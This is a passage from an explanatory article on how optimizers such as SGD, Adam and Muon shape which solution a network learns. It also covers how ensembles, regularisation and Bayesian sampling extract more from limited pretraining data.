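The solution (1, 2) is also the shortest weight vector that fits. Every exact fit has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1), because moving along (2, −1) leaves the output at 5. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, so the squared length is 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0. The fit (5, 0) has t = 2 and a squared length of 25.

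Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the general result for linear models with squared loss. If gradient descent converges to an exact fit, it reaches the exact fit closest to the starting weights, whatever the learning rate. Random batches don't change this, and neither does momentum if training starts from zero. A different starting point can lead to a different fit. For example, from (1, 0), gradient descent ends at (1.8, 1.6).

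A simple model of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Here both entries always have the same sign, so every step changes both weights equally. Starting from zero, the weights stay equal, and if the steps shrink over time they settle at (5/3, 5/3). This is the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible, since w₁ + 2w₂ can't reach 5 if both weights are below 5/3. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) includes a lemma showing that, in cases like this one, Adam itself ends at the same point, as do RMSProp and AdaGrad, an older method that divides each gradient entry by the square root of the sum of its past squared values.

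| Method | Final weights | Length | Largest weight | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign updates | (5/3, 5/3) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Gradient descent and sign updates both fit the training point perfectly but give different predictions on new inputs. Gradient descent predicts correctly if the data come from y = x₁ + 2x₂, while sign updates do so if both inputs affect y equally. Muon would learn the same function as gradient descent here, because these weights form a matrix with a single row, and orthonormalising such a matrix only rescales it.

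The result for sign updates is less general than the one for gradient descent because it assumes that the signs of the gradient never change. Gunasekar and colleagues tested an update based on another measure of length, on a problem with two training points and three weights. The final weights depended on the learning rate, and even with tiny steps they weren't the smallest weights, by that measure, that fit the data.

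Wilson and colleagues also built a classification task in which equal-sized weights perform very badly. The first input equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and the next two inputs are always 1. Each example also has private inputs that are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Positive examples have one private input and negative examples have five.

Adam finds a fit in which all nonzero weights have the same size. Up to a common factor, a positive training example scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and a negative one scores −1 + 2 − 5 = −4, where the terms come from the label, the constant inputs and the private inputs, in that order. A new example's private inputs have weights of zero, so its score is the label plus 2, which is always positive. Adam therefore misclassifies every new negative example. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, gradient descent gives the first input, which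 equals the label, a weight of 0.98 and the constant inputs only 0.007 each, so it classifies every new example correctly. The task is contrived, and the two-weight example shows that equal weights can work better on other data.

### Maximum margins

The usual loss for training a classifier has no minimum when the model can classify every training example correctly. Suppose the model predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x, with loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). If some w classifies every example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing as training continues, but only their direction affects the predicted labels.

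Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(ŵ·x) ≥ 1 for every training example, and the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The theorem assumes a linear model, separable classes, a smooth loss that falls off exponentially, and a small enough learning rate. The starting weights don't matter.

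An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score y(w·x) grows. If two examples have scores of 5 and 6, the one with the higher score contributes about 37% as much as the other. Once the weights are ten times as large, the scores are 50 and 60, and the higher-scoring example contributes only 0.005% as much. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary have any influence. The weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin separator.

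The weight vector approaches its final direction very slowly. Its distance from that direction falls as 1/log t, so halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Zhao describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it. This slow rotation may explain why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors. It also means that a real run can stop far from the direction the theorem predicts.

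Other optimizers maximise different margins. Gunasekar and colleagues studied methods that choose each step to lower the loss as fast as possible for the step's size, under some chosen measure of size. With an exponential loss and a linear model, each method tends towards the largest margin relative to its measure. This holds for every such measure, unlike with squared loss. Later work proved similar results for Adam and Muon on linear models. The last column below applies these results to a single positive example at (1, 2).

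| Optimizer | Measure of the weights' size | Final direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Square root of the sum of squares | (1, 2) |
| Sign updates and Adam | Largest single weight | (1, 1) |
| Muon | Largest singular value of any weight matrix | (1, 2) |

On the new input (3, −2), the direction (1, 2) gives a negative label and (1, 1) gives a positive one.

### Beyond linear models

Lyu and Li proved that some of this theory extends to gradient descent on homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For example, doubling both weights in the model w₁w₂x quadruples its output. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on machine-learning research, Lyu and Li also saw margins keep growing on MNIST and CIFAR after the networks had fitted the training data.

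In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that Adam and Muon tend towards the margins in the table on these networks too. They assume two categories, a learning rate that decays at a suitable speed, and weights that settle into a direction that fits the data. They also treat training as continuous and leave out weight decay, Adam's constant ε and the errors in Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration. Under these assumptions, the final direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. A network can meet those conditions without having the largest possible margin, just as a function can be flat at a point that isn't its maximum.

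To test the theory, they trained networks with one hidden layer to tell even digits from odd ones, using 2,048 MNIST images and ten random seeds. Each family of methods achieved the largest margin by its own measure, both with squared ReLU units, which the theorem covers, and with ordinary ReLU units. For ordinary ReLUs, the proof needs an extra assumption that these runs seemed to violate.

The theorems are still far from describing a large language model. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, makes a network non-homogeneous. Weight decay stops the weights from growing forever, and a language model never predicts all its training text correctly. A larger margin of a given kind also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on new data. Gronich and Vardi leave open the question of when an informed choice of optimizer would improve generalisation.

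### Flat and sharp minima

Another explanation of the optimizer's influence is the shape of the loss around the final weights. At a flat minimum, the loss rises slowly as the weights move away, and at a sharp one it rises quickly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better. Rounding the weights at a flat minimum hardly changes the loss, so they need only a short description, which suggests a simpler solution. Pascanu and colleagues summarise the argument that the noise in SGD keeps it from settling in sharp minima. The same idea led to SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), an optimizer meant to improve generalisation rather than speed up training. It takes its gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher.

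The main objection, which Laurent Dinh and others raised in 2017, is that rescaling the weights changes the sharpness without changing the function. For example, if the model f(x; w) = w₁w₂x is trained on the point x = 1, y = 5, any weights whose product is 5 fit exactly and compute the same function, 5x, but their sharpness, w₁² + w₂², varies.

| Weights | Function | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (√5, √5) | 5x | 10 |
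| (1, 5) | 5x | 26 |
| (0.1, 50) | 5x | 2,500 |

A model that predicts abx from an input x, trained with the loss ½(ab − 5)², makes the same predictions at (a, b) = (√5, √5) as at (1, 5), but the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian) is 10 at the first point and 26 at the second. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 is stable only where the sharpness is below 20, so it could settle at the first point but not the second. This preference for flatness has no effect on the predictions. Similarly, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten in a ReLU network and dividing the next layer's weights by ten can change the sharpness without changing the predictions.

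Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalises. But training from ordinary starting weights may rarely produce such lopsided copies, so among the solutions it does reach, flatter ones could still generalise better. A fair test needs a measure of flatness that doesn't change under rescaling. Batch noise also isn't essential, since the full-batch experiments described earlier replaced it with an explicit penalty and reached comparable accuracy.

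### Adam, SGD and the effect of tuning

Wilson and colleagues also compared optimizers on real tasks: image classification, character-level language modelling and two kinds of sentence parsing. They used five random starts for each task. On CIFAR-10, SGD had a test error of 7.65%, while the best adaptive method, RMSProp, had 9.60%. The paper helped establish the conventional wisdom that Adam and similar methods generalise worse than SGD.

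On CIFAR-10, SGD also ended with a lower training error, so that result doesn't show that the methods produced different functions at equal loss. One of the parsing tasks is more informative, because Adam without learning-rate decay had the best training score but did noticeably worse than tuned Adam on held-out sentences. The best held-out scores were close, at 91.24 for SGD and 91.11 for Adam.

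*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) challenged Wilson and colleagues' conclusion. With careful tuning, Adam and other adaptive methods never did worse than SGD or momentum, because a more general optimizer can be tuned to match its special cases. If Adam's constant ε is much larger than √v̂, the divisor hardly varies between weights and Adam behaves like momentum. Wilson and colleagues had tuned only the learning rate and its decay. Fuller tuning can keep Adam from doing worse, but a version tuned to behave like momentum may no longer favor the kinds of solutions Adam usually finds.

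Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, separated the strength of Adam's division from the learning rate. They replaced the square root in the denominator with a general power:

step = −η m̂ / (v̂ + ε)ᵖ

With p = 0 this is close to momentum, and with p = ½ it is close to Adam. Suppose one weight's gradient is steadily 1 and another's is steadily 0.01. Their steps then differ by a factor of 100 at p = 0, 10 at p = ¼ and 1 at p = ½. Changing the learning rate doesn't change these ratios, because it multiplies both steps equally.

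In controlled experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss rather than after the same number of steps. Most of the learning rate's effect disappeared, but p still affected how training distributed its updates. That effect follows partly from the formula, so it is weak evidence about the final function. On CIFAR-100, however, changing p also changed which images the network found hard. A larger p lowered the loss more on most images but could raise it on the worst ones.

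### Equal errors, different predictions

Two models can have the same error and still make different predictions. If the correct value is 0 and the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 1, a model that predicts 0.1 and a model that predicts −0.1 both have a mean squared error of 1.01. Their predictions differ by 0.2, about a fifth of the typical error.

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in forecasts of stock volatility, the size of a stock's price swings. They trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each of the 12 combinations. They ran each combination with 13 seeds and tested it on 564,795 observations. Average normalised errors were all between 0.575 and 0.591, and 59 of the 66 pairwise comparisons between combinations showed no statistically significant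 difference.

To separate the optimizer's effect from chance, the team repeated the training with each optimizer from the same three sets of starting weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimizer did. Two optimizers' predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but their error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of it. Recurrent networks trained with Muon relied more on the middle of the price history than those trained with Adam, which relied more on recent days.

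The differences also affected the portfolios the team built by ranking stocks on the forecasts. The amount of trading varied by up to 58% at similar ratios of return to risk, before trading costs. But a simple linear model had a lower error (0.567) than any of the networks. Many functions predict such noisy data about equally well, so the study is strong evidence that the optimizer changes which function a network learns, but it provides no evidence that any optimizer leads to a more accurate one.

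### Learning a rule or fitting noise

*The Rich and the Simple* linked Adam to richer features and decision boundaries than SGD's, meaning the network uses more of the available evidence instead of one easy cue. Zhang and Liu (2026) later tested how far such advantages depend on training conditions in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*. Using three random seeds, they trained networks with one hidden layer on synthetic tasks for which they knew the correct rule.

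In one task, the label was the product of two hidden signs. Each example belonged to one of three types, which made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, and its type determined which two signs were multiplied. The inputs also included a misleading cue and many irrelevant background values. The table gives test accuracy on the rarest type.

| Training | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
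| All weights trainable | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Weights from background inputs frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

Muon's 12-point lead over SGD disappeared when the network could no longer adapt to the background, even though the rule and the rarity of the examples stayed the same. Muon's advantage therefore depended on the chance to fit noise and wasn't simply a better ability to learn rare patterns.

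Changing what the network could fit sometimes mattered more than changing the optimizer. In a harder task, all 20 optimizer configurations scored about 50%, or chance, on the most difficult examples. Freezing the weights attached to irrelevant inputs raised accuracy to between 68% and 71% for SGD, Adam and Muon. Hiding those inputs only at test time didn't help, so they had already impaired what the network learned during training.

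The ranking also changed from task to task. In one task, the label was the majority vote of 17 signs, and a single misleading cue matched the label in about 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. When the cue was wrong, Muon got 25% of answers right, compared with 36% for SGD and 38% for Adam. On parity of ten hidden signs, SGD got 85% right, Adam 78% and Muon 75%.

Zhang and Liu selected each network by its validation accuracy, so these comparisons aren't at equal loss. The intervention also required knowing which inputs were irrelevant, and in the harder task it froze about 97% of the weights. Still, the results are a reason not to describe any optimizer as generally better at learning rules.

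### How much of a network's width is used

In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (Jha and Reagen, 2026), the comparison is between the internal activity of language models trained with AdamW and Muon. The base model had 160 million weights, and its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, came in eight widths. Jha and Reagen measured how many directions the activity in these layers effectively uses:

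effective number of directions = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the activity along direction i. Four directions with equal variance give 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.06.

They then fitted the number of directions in use to a power of the layer's width. For rare tokens, the exponent was 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. Doubling the width therefore increased the number by about 36% with AdamW and slightly more than doubled it with Muon. With a base model of 350 million weights, the exponents were 0.39 with AdamW and 1.13 with Muon. Tuning the learning rate didn't eliminate the difference.

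Those models had different losses. For a matched comparison, Jha and Reagen trained models with AdamW for 12,000 steps, which gave about the same validation loss as 6,000 steps with a version of Dion, a relative of Muon that updates only some directions at each step. Across all tokens, the exponent was 0.50 for Dion and 0.03 for AdamW, so the extra width had almost no systematic effect on the number of directions AdamW used. The models differed in internal structure despite their similar losses, but this doesn't show that the one using more directions is more capable.

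### Designing optimizers for their solutions

Pascanu and colleagues think researchers should take advantage of such differences. They see an optimizer as a source of inductive bias, just as an architecture is, and think people should design optimizers for the properties they want in the final network, even if this slows training.

One of their examples multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size, which keeps many weights near zero. In the two-weight model, with a power of one, starting weights of (0.001, 0.001) and very small steps, training ends near (0.05, 2.48). That is close to (0, 2.5), the exact fit that uses only the second input. Training is slow while the weights are small, but the resulting sparsity is useful because people can delete the near-zero weights from the finished network with little loss of accuracy.

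The choice of optimizer can also affect how much a network forgets when it learns something new. SGD and Adam treat each weight's gradient separately, so they can change several weights to correct the same error and then have to undo some of the change. Shampoo takes account of how different weights' gradients vary together. Pascanu and colleagues argue that it therefore avoids this wasted movement and disturbs less of what the network has already learned. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order, and tuned each optimizer separately. At the end, Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three versions. When the networks were instead trained on two digit classes at a time, Adam kept high accuracy only on the last pair, while Shampoo retained some accuracy on earlier ones. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help.

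Pascanu and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit easily with Jha and Reagen's. In the MNIST test, activity in networks trained with Shampoo occupied fewer effective directions than in those trained with SGD or AdamW, which Pascanu and colleagues consider an advantage because it leaves room for later tasks. Jha and Reagen found that networks trained with Muon, a close relative of Shampoo, used more directions than those trained with AdamW, and they consider this a better use of capacity. Both findings could be right, since the networks and tasks were very different, but the number of directions can't serve as a general measure of quality.

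Other methods can produce the same properties without a change of optimizer. In the sparse example, the equivalent change to the architecture gives the same path, and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights also favours (0, 2.5). Replaying old examples reduces forgetting. In Zhang and Liu's harder task, freezing weights worked where changing the optimizer had failed.

Pascanu and colleagues accept that changing the architecture may achieve whatever changing the optimizer can, but argue that the optimizer is sometimes more convenient to change, especially when someone is fine-tuning an existing model and can't alter its architecture. They also reject leaving everything to the data, because every training method already favors some solutions over others, whether or not anyone intended it. These are good reasons to study how optimizers affect the solutions that training reaches, but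 they don't show that a specially designed optimizer would outperform a standard one combined with the best available penalty, data and tuning.

For language models, the value of this approach depends on whether equal pretraining loss means equal performance on later tasks. If it does, speed matters most. The tuned comparisons described earlier suggest that it doesn't always. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon had a slightly lower loss than AdamW but no better average score on language tasks. In NVIDIA's comparison at 72 billion weights, Muon had a lower loss and scored higher on coding but lower on mathematics.

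Neither comparison held the loss equal, and the NVIDIA runs differed in more than the optimizer. Two runs with the same optimizer could also differ by a few points. A better test would train models to the same pretraining loss with each optimizer, using several random seeds, and check whether their task scores differ more between optimizers than between seeds.

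## Getting a better fit from the same data

When the supply of training data is fixed, researchers can still lower a language model's loss on new text by repeating the data, applying much stronger weight decay and averaging the predictions of several networks. In one 2025 study, these methods lowered the loss as much as training on 3.75 times as much data would have. Hardly any of the measured improvement came from new optimizers, and the methods still use gradient descent to train every network.

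### Averaging over all the weights that fit

An ordinary training run produces one set of weights. Bayesian inference instead uses every possible set, and gives more influence to those that were plausible beforehand and fit the data well. It needs a prior p(w), which assigns a probability to each setting of the weights before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

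where p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the training data D. The prediction for a new input x is an average over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In the earlier example with two weights, (1, 2) and (5, 0) both fit the only training point. Suppose these are the only candidates, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Both fit the data equally well, so their posterior probabilities are also 0.8 and 0.2. For the input (1, 0), they predict 1 and 5, which gives a weighted average of 1.8. If (1, 2) is right in 80% of such problems, predicting 1.8 gives an average squared error of 2.56, the lowest possible, while always predicting 1 gives 3.2. But if (5, 0) is right in 80% of them, predicting 1.8 gives an error of 8.32, while always predicting 5 gives 3.2.

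Bayesian averaging is therefore optimal on average over problems drawn from the prior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) adds that the model of how the data arise from the weights must be correct and the posterior must be calculated exactly. Nobody knows the right prior for images or text. Researchers usually give every weight the same Gaussian prior because it is convenient, so a different prior or architecture could still do better than the exact Bayesian average under that prior.

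### Sampling real networks

The integral covers millions of weights, so researchers approximate it by drawing sample networks from the posterior and averaging their predictions. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to do this as accurately as they could. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which lower ground means higher posterior probability. In each round, it gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior distribution. Every small step uses the gradient on the full training set.

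For a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, one sample took 70,248 steps. Running three chains and keeping 240 samples from each took as much computation as 60 million passes of SGD over the data. The samples' averaged predictions were more accurate than those of one SGD network or an average of 50 SGD networks. Sampling also did better than SGD and ensembles on CIFAR-100 and on classifying film reviews. SGD therefore leaves some of the information in the data unused, although sampling this way takes too much computation to be a practical training method.

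The advantage disappeared when the test images differed from the training images. Izmailov and colleagues compared five methods on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, and sampling did worst. Under strong corruption, even a single SGD network did better. This doesn't contradict the theory, because Bayesian averaging is optimal only for new data from the same source as the training data.

Earlier researchers found that Bayesian neural networks predict better when the posterior is raised to a power above 1, which concentrates it on the most probable weights. This "cold posterior" effect shouldn't occur if the prior, the data model and the calculation are all correct. Izmailov and colleagues attributed it largely to random alterations of the training images. Cheng and colleagues left these out and still found a strong effect when using approximations that need little compute and treat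 the weights as independent of each other. Switching between four simple priors made little difference. Poor results from a practical Bayesian method may therefore be due more to its approximations than to the Bayesian approach itself.

Sampling takes much less computation than it did in 2021. In *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling now takes about as long as the training that precedes it. On CIFAR-10, a sampled network with 11 million weights reached 91% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ensemble. In a test that sampled 218 million of the Llama 3 language model's 8 billion weights, sampling was better at detecting unfamiliar text but had a higher loss on English (4.40, compared with 4.20 for SGD). The sampling also starts from networks that gradient methods have already trained.

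Deep ensembles are a simpler approximation that averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starts. If two networks predict 4 and 7 and the right answer is 5, their squared errors are 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average. Their mean prediction, 5.5, has a squared error of 0.25. The difference, 2.25, is the average squared distance of the two predictions from their mean, so averaging helps most when accurate networks disagree. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found that, for networks that predict from tables of data, ensembles removed more error than methods that sampled only around one trained network.

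### More from 200 million tokens

Companies have mostly trained language models on fresh text, but estimates suggest that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training quadruples. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), who cite these estimates in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. They used AdamW throughout.

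The obvious approach is to repeat the data and enlarge the model. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a 2023 study found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes falls quickly. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes raised the loss on text the model hadn't seen, as did making the model too large. Even with the best number of passes for each, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

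They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. Larger models now always did better, and the loss followed

L(N) = 0.05/N¹·⁰² + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. By this formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

Ensembles did better still. One made of three 300-million-weight models had a lower loss than the formula predicts for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single network tends to learn only some of the useful features in the data, while separately trained networks learn different ones. Compared with the best settings for a single model, doubling the number of passes through the data and halving the weight decay makes each network overfit more but generally improves the ensemble.

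The saving in the table is the amount of data the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss, divided by 200 million tokens. The limits are extrapolations to infinitely large models and, in the last row, to infinitely many of them.

| Recipe | Best or limiting loss | Saving in the limit | Largest saving measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated data, usual weight decay | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
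| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The measured 3.75-fold saving came from five models with 1.4 billion weights each. Training each one for 16 passes would take roughly 11,000 times as much computation in total as training a single 10-million-weight model, the Chinchilla size for this much text, for one pass. The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but companies use trillions.

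An ensemble is also slow to use, because every member has to process the input. Distillation reduces this computation by training one network to imitate another. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-weight models generate text, then trained a single new 300-million-weight model on a mixture of this and the real text. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Distilling from a single model also helped, even though that model had been trained on only the same 200 million tokens.

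The team also continued training an existing 3-billion-weight model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. But the 73-billion-token run used the original study's settings, and a smaller batch size alone had raised the score at 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the apparent saving in data came from tuning.

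### The 2026 contest

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the problem into a contest. Entrants get 100 million training tokens and try to reach the lowest loss on new text. Separate tracks have different time limits, and one has almost none. The baseline, which reached a loss of 3.402, already used a weight decay of 1.6 and the Muon optimiser, which had done better than AdamW and SOAP in the organisers' tests.

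Each record comes with a description of what changed, so one can roughly separate the sources of improvement. On the one-hour track, the loss fell by 0.207 between late February and late April.

| Kind of change | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.108 |
| Averaging weights from different points in training | 0.034 |
| Order of the training data | 0.033 |
| Learning-rate and weight-decay settings | 0.015 |
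| Extra prediction targets and randomly skipped layers | 0.008 |
| Starting weights | 0.006 |
| New update rule (a variant of Muon) | 0.003 |

The division is approximate, because some entries changed several things and the order of the changes affects how much each one seems to contribute. Even so, architecture accounts for about half of the one-hour improvement, and the new update rule for less than 2%. On the two-hour track, the same variant of Muon lowered the loss by 0.009.

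On the unlimited track, averaging the predictions of eight models lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.264. Later, training each model partly to match the previous one's predictions lowered the loss from 3.166 to 3.126. By 23 April, a larger ensemble with several other changes had reached 3.001.

In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reported 2.987. Their method avoids training every member from scratch:

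1. A run repeatedly raises the learning rate and lowers it again, while weight decay moves the opposite way. At the end of each cycle, every two passes over the data, it saves a copy of the weights.
2. After a warm-up, each cycle trains the network to match the previous copy's predicted probabilities as well as the real text.
3. A separate optimization on a small held-out set chooses how much weight each copy's predictions get in the final average.

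This reached a loss of 3.003 with 256 passes in total, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. It matched those models after about 56 passes. Without the second component, the loss was 3.028. The record of 2.987 took 960 passes and produced 480 copies.

Mandal and colleagues describe their best result as 12.9 times as data-efficient as a standard baseline. But their eight separate models were already about 10 times as data-efficient as that baseline, thanks to earlier improvements such as stronger regularisation and ensembling. The new method therefore added a further factor of about 1.3. It improves training by changing how it explores and combines solutions, but it still uses gradient steps to train each copy and AdamW to set the weights for the final average.

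### Regularisation, objectives and architecture

Other comparisons show that weak regularisation is easily mistaken for a flaw in the training method. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words, had seemed better than ordinary models when data were scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this at 257 million weights, where the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, so the diffusion model lost its advantage. Adding masking to ordinary training as a second loss did help a little, and they estimate that it was worth about 1.3 times as much data.

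Changing the architecture can bring a similar benefit. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a network that reuses computation from one position in the text at the next. A standard network needed 1.38 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. Muon's advantage over AdamW was at most about 1.4 times in most of the earlier tuned comparisons.

Repeated data can help outside language too. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) applied one such recipe to other kinds of data in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*. Their models matched others trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. They compared their models with established recipes in each field, so these figures may include gains from better tuning.

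Even with these methods, computation does not fully replace data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million weights on repeated and paraphrased text. The value of each extra token fell as they added more and eventually levelled off.

### Comparing networks with people

People learn language from far less text than networks do, which might suggest that a much better training method exists. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, estimate that a person learns from about 200 million tokens (roughly 30,000 a day for 18 years), compared with 30 trillion for a language model. They call this a millionfold gap, although their figures give a ratio of 150,000.

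This ratio isn't a speed-up in the sense used for optimizers, because the two learners don't reach the same result. A large language model learns many languages and more specialist knowledge than any one person has, while people can do things the model can't. Nobody has measured how many tokens a network needs to match a person on everything a person learns.

The count of 200 million tokens also leaves out the experience accumulated through evolution, which shaped the brain's wiring and learning rules over a very long time. The human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. But it can supply a useful architecture and inductive bias, whereas a neural network starts from random weights.

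The token count also leaves out the other senses. A child who hears the word "cup" may be looking at one, holding it or spilling it. Text can convey this only indirectly.

Children also influence what they learn from, by asking questions, trying things out and getting replies that fit the situation. This can greatly reduce the data needed, even with the same method of inference. Finding an unknown cutoff between 1 and a million takes about 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, but finding it from random examples takes on the order of a million. A model in pre-training usually has no influence over which text it gets next.

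Vegesna and colleagues suggest that network size explains part of the gap. They count each of the brain's connections as a weight, which gives people 500,000 weights per token, while the Chinchilla ratio is one weight for every 20 tokens. Extrapolating from their group's experiments, they recommend about 7,000 times the Chinchilla number of weights for a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, given enough computation. The extrapolation is very long, and counting connections as weights is a crude comparison. If they are right, much larger networks could close part of the gap without a new optimizer.
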